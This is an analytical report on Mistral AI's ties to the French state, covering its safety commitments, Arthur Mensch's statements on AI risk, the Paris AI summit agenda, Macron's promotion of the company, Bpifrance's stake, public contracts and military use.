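Mistral has released safety tools, including Shieldstral, an open-weight model published in August 2026 that checks text and images against rules. A developer writes a rule as a question, and Shieldstral returns a yes or no with a score, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026). This helps customers filter what an AI product produces, but it does not commit Mistral to holding back a dangerous model.

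The commitment matters more as Mistral's models improve. In October 2026 Mistral launched a public preview of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that it described as state of the art among open models for work including cybersecurity. It said it would release the weights by the end of the month, and any safety threshold has to apply before such a release.

### Mensch's views on risk

In 2024 Mensch told the French Senate that AI was just software, and that people who write software always control what it does. This describes AI development poorly, because programmers write the training procedure, but the model's behaviour comes out of the training, and nobody can determine it in advance by inspecting the parameters. Mensch was more careful with the deputies in 2026, when he said that a model answers a question "comme il veut" (as it likes) and that Mistral did not claim to have completely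 solved bias. He also said there was a real safety issue once models could take irreversible actions, and that Mistral had a team working on it.

At the same hearing, a deputy asked about Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Mensch accused an American competitor of being very good at "marketing de la peur", or marketing by fear. He said that the ability to find such flaws had been growing steadily and predictably at every developer for six months, and that Mistral's own models could find all the flaws publicly credited to Mythos.

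If Mensch was right, Mistral had models with a serious offensive ability but had not published when it would withhold one. His comparison also favored Mistral, because a flaw is much easier to find once someone has announced where it is. He took the ability seriously enough to say that France could not let Mythos scan its army's code.

He did warn of some dangers. He called the economic outlook "assez explosive" (fairly explosive), with jobs disappearing, users competing for electricity and a growing trade deficit. He worried that people stop thinking when a machine does the work for them. On military uses, he said a company had no democratic legitimacy to tell an army what it could do with the technology. He mostly stressed risks that a strong European AI company would help to reduce. He hardly mentioned the risk that a developer might lose control of its own model, which would be a reason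 for Mistral to slow down.

By September 2026 he was also accusing his rivals of "negligence". According to Constantin (2026) in *'A cover for the negligence'*, he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for it and that Mistral would not slow down.

### The critics and the organisers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. He expected AI systems with the combined abilities of a "country of geniuses" within two or three years, and wanted governments to show more urgency about security and economic disruption. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had chaired an international scientific report on the dangers of advanced AI, published less than two weeks earlier. He also called the summit a missed opportunity, saying that scientific evidence pointed to major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them far more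 seriously.

Mensch's suspicion of fear as a sales technique could apply to Amodei, who sells models. It does not work for Bengio, who does not.

Bouverot, who organised the summit as Macron's envoy, had said beforehand that she did not want to talk only about risks, because the opportunities were real too. The organisers could also point to the scientific conference, the theme of trust and the creation of INESIA, France's new evaluation institute, ten days before the summit. But the critics wanted leaders to agree on something new about the gravest risks, not to devote the whole summit to risk. The declaration contains no such agreement.

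### Why the agenda changed

Mistral had reason to want a summit about investment, and it had access, since Mensch and O had sat on the French AI Commission with Bouverot. But no public document connects Mistral to the choice of agenda, and several other causes would have pushed France toward the same agenda without Mistral.

France planned the summit's programme months before the two events most often used to explain it, Donald Trump's return to power and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The British press release of 21 May 2024 already used the title "AI Action Summit", and the preparatory groups began meeting that summer. Trump won the election in November, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. These events did affect the mood in Paris and the American refusal to sign. R1 also helped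 Mistral by suggesting that a smaller laboratory could still compete.

Worry about growth fits the dates better. The French AI Commission had warned in March 2024 that France was falling behind. In September of that year, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, made a similar case about the European economy. An Élysée (2025) briefing three days before the summit listed attracting investment to Europe and developing future AI champions among the summit's aims.

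France adopted its national AI strategy in 2018, five years before Mistral was founded, and Bouverot traced the summit's origins to it in the official press kit. Macron had also held an annual investment fair, Choose France, since 2018. In his speech at the Grand Palais he called the summit "the collective 'Choose for AI'" and asked his audience to choose France. He would very probably have given much the same speech if Mistral had never existed, naming another start-up in the line about Peugeot and Citroën.

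Other host countries also shifted the summits away from safety. Britain and South Korea had already widened the agenda at the Seoul summit, and India called the summit that followed Paris, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

Favouritism better explains what France did not do. France was hosting the summit that marked the deadline for the Seoul promises, yet on the eve of it President Macron gave an interview advertising the products of Mistral, which had not delivered the framework it promised. He could have asked for the framework in that interview. If French officials pressed Mistral in private, their efforts had produced no visible result sixteen months later.

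## Presidential promotion, public money and state contracts, 2025 to 2026

Macron kept promoting Mistral publicly after the summit, while the state became more involved with the company as an investor and a customer. The state's money is harder to trace because Bpifrance has kept the price of its first investments secret, and Mensch gave parliament percentages, not contract values.

### Macron's phone calls

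In June 2025 Macron appeared at the Viva Tech conference in Paris with Mensch and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, as Mistral and Nvidia announced a cloud service. Mistral, until then mainly a developer of models, would run data centres in France with Nvidia chips and sell companies an alternative to the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Macron called the project "a game changer".

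According to PYMNTS's *French President Rallies Behind Mistral-Nvidia Cloud Partnership* (2025), Huang said he had told Macron in the president's office that Mensch needed the backing of France's largest companies. Macron asked which companies and offered to call them. "And he called them," Huang said. Within days, Macron had won leading French executives' support for the project.

Huang did not name the companies or say what Macron asked of them, so nobody can match a call to a contract. But the story is credible, because Huang told it at an event where Macron was also speaking. Presidents often lobby foreign governments for their exporters, though they less often call domestic companies on behalf of a supplier. Large French companies have many reasons to keep on good terms with the Élysée.

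Huang had a commercial interest in asking because Nvidia was selling the chips. Nvidia was also a Mistral shareholder by the time of Mistral's next funding round, in September 2025. Macron was promoting French independence, but his calls also helped Nvidia, an American company, sell its chips.

In June 2026 Macron claimed, generously, that Mistral allowed France to compete with American and Chinese models. Even Mistral Large 4, which the company unveiled in October, fell short of the best American systems. In Mistral's own preliminary results, it was competitive with Chinese open models on several tasks, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026). Developers choose which results to publish, so these probably show the model at its best. In November the news agency AFP still described Mistral's technology as behind that of both its American and Chinese competitors.

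Macron's claim is fairer if he meant competing for customers. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale inquiry in May 2026 that Mistral made about a quarter of its revenue outside Europe.

### Who owns Mistral

The French state owns part of Mistral through Bpifrance, a bank whose shareholders are the state and the Caisse des dépôts, a public financial institution (Bpifrance, 2026). Bpifrance invested in Mistral's first funding round, in June 2023, and in its second. Electron Libre's *The BPI's opaque dual investment in Mistral AI* reported that the bank kept the amounts confidential, and called this all the more worrying because Cédric O was a shareholder in Mistral.

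Bpifrance invested again in September 2025, when Mistral raised 1.7 billion euros at a valuation of 11.7 billion, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). Tech.eu's *Investor profile* (2026) lists Bpifrance in four Mistral rounds, which raised a total of 5.5 billion from all investors. That total is too large to exclude the September 2026 round, so Bpifrance seems to have taken part in it too.

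Bpifrance does not appear to have published the size of its stake in Mistral, but it is probably small. In the 2025 round, ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for producing advanced chips, invested 1.3 billion euros and ended up with about 11 per cent of Mistral. Bpifrance and at least six other investors put in the remaining 400 million, which bought about 3.4 per cent at that valuation. Bpifrance also had its shares from 2023, which later rounds will have diluted.

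Deputies have complained that Bpifrance publishes no complete list of its holdings. According to the Assemblée nationale, Alexis Zajdenweber, who oversees the state's shareholdings, told them that funds usually keep such information confidential. This is normal for an investor, but the public has a stronger claim to know about a company that the president advertises on television.

Bpifrance has a seat on the board of Campus IA, the data-centre project in which Mistral has a tiny stake, but is not known to have one at Mistral. Thierry Sommelet, who represents the bank at Campus IA, did not include Mistral when he listed his board seats for the inquiry in April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 30*, 2026).

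Foreign investors own much more. In May 2026 Mensch said that venture capital funds, mostly American, owned under 30 per cent of the company. He admitted that part of the profit on Mistral would therefore go back to the United States.

In September 2026, South Korea's Samsung led a 3 billion euro round that valued Mistral at more than 21 billion euros, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. If that valuation includes the new money, the round's investors bought about a seventh of the company. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund, which the investment firm EQT manages, co-led the round, according to Kitson (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a valuation of €21bn*. BFM Bourse's *Eurazeo mise à nouveau sur Mistral* reported that the French firm Eurazeo also took part.

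The same day, *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française* (Boero, 2026) asked whether a company with American, Asian and Gulf investors was still French. Its founders are French, its headquarters are in France, and Mensch says he is working towards a stock market listing, not a sale. But Bpifrance's stake is probably too small to block a sale by vote. To stop one, the government would have to use its legal power to block foreign takeovers of sensitive companies.

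After reports that Apple was interested in Mistral, a deputy asked the government how it would prevent a foreign takeover and whether it would make public investment conditional on national control, according to the Assemblée nationale. Such a condition would make sense, because if the state supports Mistral for the sake of sovereignty, it loses most of what it paid for when a foreign company buys the firm.

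### What the state buys

Mensch named three French public customers at his hearing: France Travail, the national employment service; the Caisse des dépôts; and Dinum, the directorate in charge of the state's shared digital services. He also spoke of work for the armed forces ministry. He gave no prices or dates for any of these contracts. The Caisse des dépôts is also an indirect owner of Mistral, through Bpifrance.

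The inquiry's rapporteur, the Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain, asked what share of Mistral's revenue came from public buyers. According to the Assemblée nationale, Mensch estimated from memory that public buyers accounted for 20 per cent of software revenue, and French public buyers for 10 per cent.

Mistral was aiming for 1 billion euros of revenue by the end of 2026. Even if all of that came from software, French public bodies would be paying at most about 100 million euros a year and public buyers everywhere about 200 million. The real figures are probably lower, because Mensch's percentages covered only software and the billion was a target.

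Mensch said France as a whole provided about 30 per cent of revenue. That would be about 300 million euros at Mistral's revenue target, and at least two-thirds of it would come from private companies such as BNP Paribas, TotalEnergies and the shipping group CMA CGM. Macron's phone calls may therefore have been worth more to Mistral than the state's own orders.

Public contracts can still help a young company beyond the revenue they bring in. Sophie Rémont, who runs innovation programmes at Bpifrance, told the inquiry that first public customers help start-ups to prove themselves. A bank that is hesitant to buy from a three-year-old supplier may well be reassured to learn that the army uses the same software.

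Mensch said he was not trying to raise the public sector's share of Mistral's revenue by much. But he wanted European governments to concentrate their digital spending on AI, where European companies were strong, instead of spreading subsidies around. He also complained mildly that Luxembourg was deploying Mistral's products across its central administration while France was doing nothing on that scale.

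### The civil service plan and the Anthropic cut-off

France moved in that direction five weeks later, on 16 June 2026, when David Amiel, the minister for public action and accounts, presented a plan for "sovereign" AI in the civil service. The government would make several AI tools available to all state employees. According to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026), it would bar employees from services such as ChatGPT, to protect sensitive data, and require them to use a French model. That very probably means Mistral, which was already supplying Dinum and has almost no French rival in general-purpose language models.

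At about the same time, the government announced 655 million euros of investment in AI, about an eighth of what the French AI Commission had wanted the state to spend each year. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA* (2026) called the sum derisory next to the hundreds of billions being spent in the United States.

The timing was good for Amiel. On 12 June the US Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), an AFP report, described the withdrawal as a two-week cut-off for all foreign countries that caused alarm in Europe. Mensch had told deputies in May that the danger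 of such a cut-off was not theoretical.

The cut-off made the plan much easier to defend, though it did not cause it, because no government prepares software for its entire staff in four days. Until June 2026, officials who worried about losing access to American AI were mostly describing something that might happen. The cut-off showed that a French company that had built its work around one of those two models could lose it overnight because of a decision in Washington, without knowing when access would return.

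However, the episode is as much an argument for open-weight models as for French ones. Nobody can withdraw a model, French or Chinese, that a ministry has downloaded and runs on its own computers. A French supplier has other advantages, because it can provide updates and engineers, and it answers to French courts. A defence ministry is also unlikely to trust a Chinese model with its secrets.

Mistral would also be exposed to an American embargo on chips. It could keep running the processors it already had but could not easily buy more. Sommelet told the inquiry that anyone working on AI has little choice but to buy from Nvidia or possibly AMD, another American company.

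### Military use

At the May hearing Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chairman, asked Mensch what ethical limits Mistral set on defence work. He had in mind Anthropic's public dispute with the US defence department. Mensch answered that Mistral, unlike some others, did not claim any right to oversee how the armed forces ministry used its products. He said Mistral advised the army on how the tools worked and how reliable they were, and the army decided how to use them. The army, he said, had a democratic legitimacy that the company lacked. He added that Mistral also worked with France's allies, under the export rules for technology with both civilian and military uses.

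He also argued that France had to put AI into autonomous weapons systems. He said Russia was already using AI in drones on a large scale, and that an army without AI-enabled countermeasures would not deter anyone.

Mensch is right that nobody elected him. But a company that refuses to supply a particular use is not giving orders to the army, which can look for another supplier or build the tool itself. Companies routinely put conditions on what they sell. The argument from legitimacy is also strongest when parliament and the public know what the army is doing, and military uses of AI are often secret.

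Mistral also knows better than its customers how its products can fail. Mensch said in the same answer that about ten designers at the company study how to keep users alert. An army in a hurry might skip those safeguards, and by Mensch's account Mistral could only advise against it.

The strength of Mensch's position depends on how many suppliers France has. One company's refusal would be a matter of conscience if there were five, but if there were only one, its refusal could leave the army without a tool it relied on, and Mensch would have something close to a veto over defence policy. By favouring a single company, France makes it harder for that company to refuse.

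### The argument over a national champion

Security of supply is the best reason for the state to favour Mistral, and the Anthropic cut-off strengthened that reason. It applies most clearly to the armed forces and the central administration, which cannot stop work while two governments negotiate.

Mensch's other main argument is that money spent on a French supplier pays for research in France. He estimated that electricity makes up only about 10 per cent of the cost of producing AI output, so a country that provides only the power and land for data centres keeps little of the value. He said the Americans had been using public orders to pay for research at home since the 1940s. He also argued that Europe would have more bargaining power with Washington if it exported some digital services instead of importing all of them.

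This point has some merit, but the sums so far are modest. Mistral planned to spend 1 billion euros on research and development in 2026, and French public orders could have covered at most a tenth of that, even if all the money had gone into research.

Much of the money would also leave France, because Mistral will spend a large part of it on American chips. Mensch said that one gigawatt of computing capacity, which Mistral hopes to have by 2029, costs 50 billion dollars over five years. The entire round led by Samsung would pay for about 7 per cent of that, so Mistral will need far more capital, probably much of it foreign.

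Lack of competition is another problem. If civil servants have to use a French model and only one French company makes a suitable one, that company has less reason to keep its prices down or its quality up. Bpifrance (2025) says that it has invested not only in Mistral but also in two other generative AI companies, Poolside and H. Mensch told deputies that Europe had to keep competition very strong, even if governments chose where to direct their spending.

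Smaller French companies may also suffer from the state's push for sovereign tools. Latombe told Bpifrance that software companies complained of a kind of schizophrenia, because one part of the state was paying them to develop office software while Dinum was building a competing product with money from the ministries. Rémont acknowledged that the companies were having to rethink their business models.

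Loyalty to French suppliers can also leave the public sector with worse tools. During the pandemic, Bpifrance had to set up a system of state-guaranteed loans in two weeks. Its deputy chief executive, Arnaud Caudoux, told the inquiry that it could not have done so without Amazon's cloud. The bank still uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft for some of its work, although its job includes financing French alternatives.

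The French state's conflict of interest is harder to fix. It owns part of Mistral, buys its products, decides where it may export military technology and helps enforce the AI Act. The economy ministry oversees the state's shareholdings and helps steer INESIA, the institute that evaluates AI models. A strict finding against Mistral could therefore reduce the value of the state's shares and embarrass the ministries that had just told their staff to use the product.

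The European Commission now has a similar problem. It supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, and its Scaleup Europe Fund has been a shareholder in one of them, Mistral, since September 2026. The fund's private manager, EQT, provides useful separation between the investment and the Commission's AI regulators. Nobody has shown that either the French state or the Commission has treated Mistral leniently because of its stake. But France could easily reduce the suspicion by publishing the size of Bpifrance's stake and the value of the state's contracts.

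### "We are not a personal project of Macron"

Macron cannot run again in April 2027, and the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen was leading the polls in November 2026. That month, Mensch spoke at a technology conference in California run by the news company Semafor. According to eNCA, his interviewer called Mistral "sort of a personal project of Macron's" and asked what would happen to it under Le Pen.

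"We are not a personal project of Macron," Mensch replied. He said that he and his co-founders happened to have built a fast-growing company in France while Macron was president. He added that Macron had been very helpful, in the same way that the American president promoted American technology around the world.

The denial is mostly fair. Macron did not found Mistral, and on Mensch's figures about 70 per cent of its revenue comes from outside France. The comparison with the American president is weaker because it only covers selling French technology abroad, while Macron also rang French companies and told French television viewers to download Mistral's app.

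A new president could stop the calls and endorsements at once. The contracts and civil service tools would take longer to undo, and a nationalist president might want to keep them, since buying French software fits nationalist politics at least as well as Macron's. Mensch said he expected support in Europe to continue because politicians of every kind could now see that AI was important.

He said he had met some of the presidential candidates, but that "many of them are not technical" and they would need to become more so before five years of very technical discussions. He did not say which candidates or what they had told him about Mistral.
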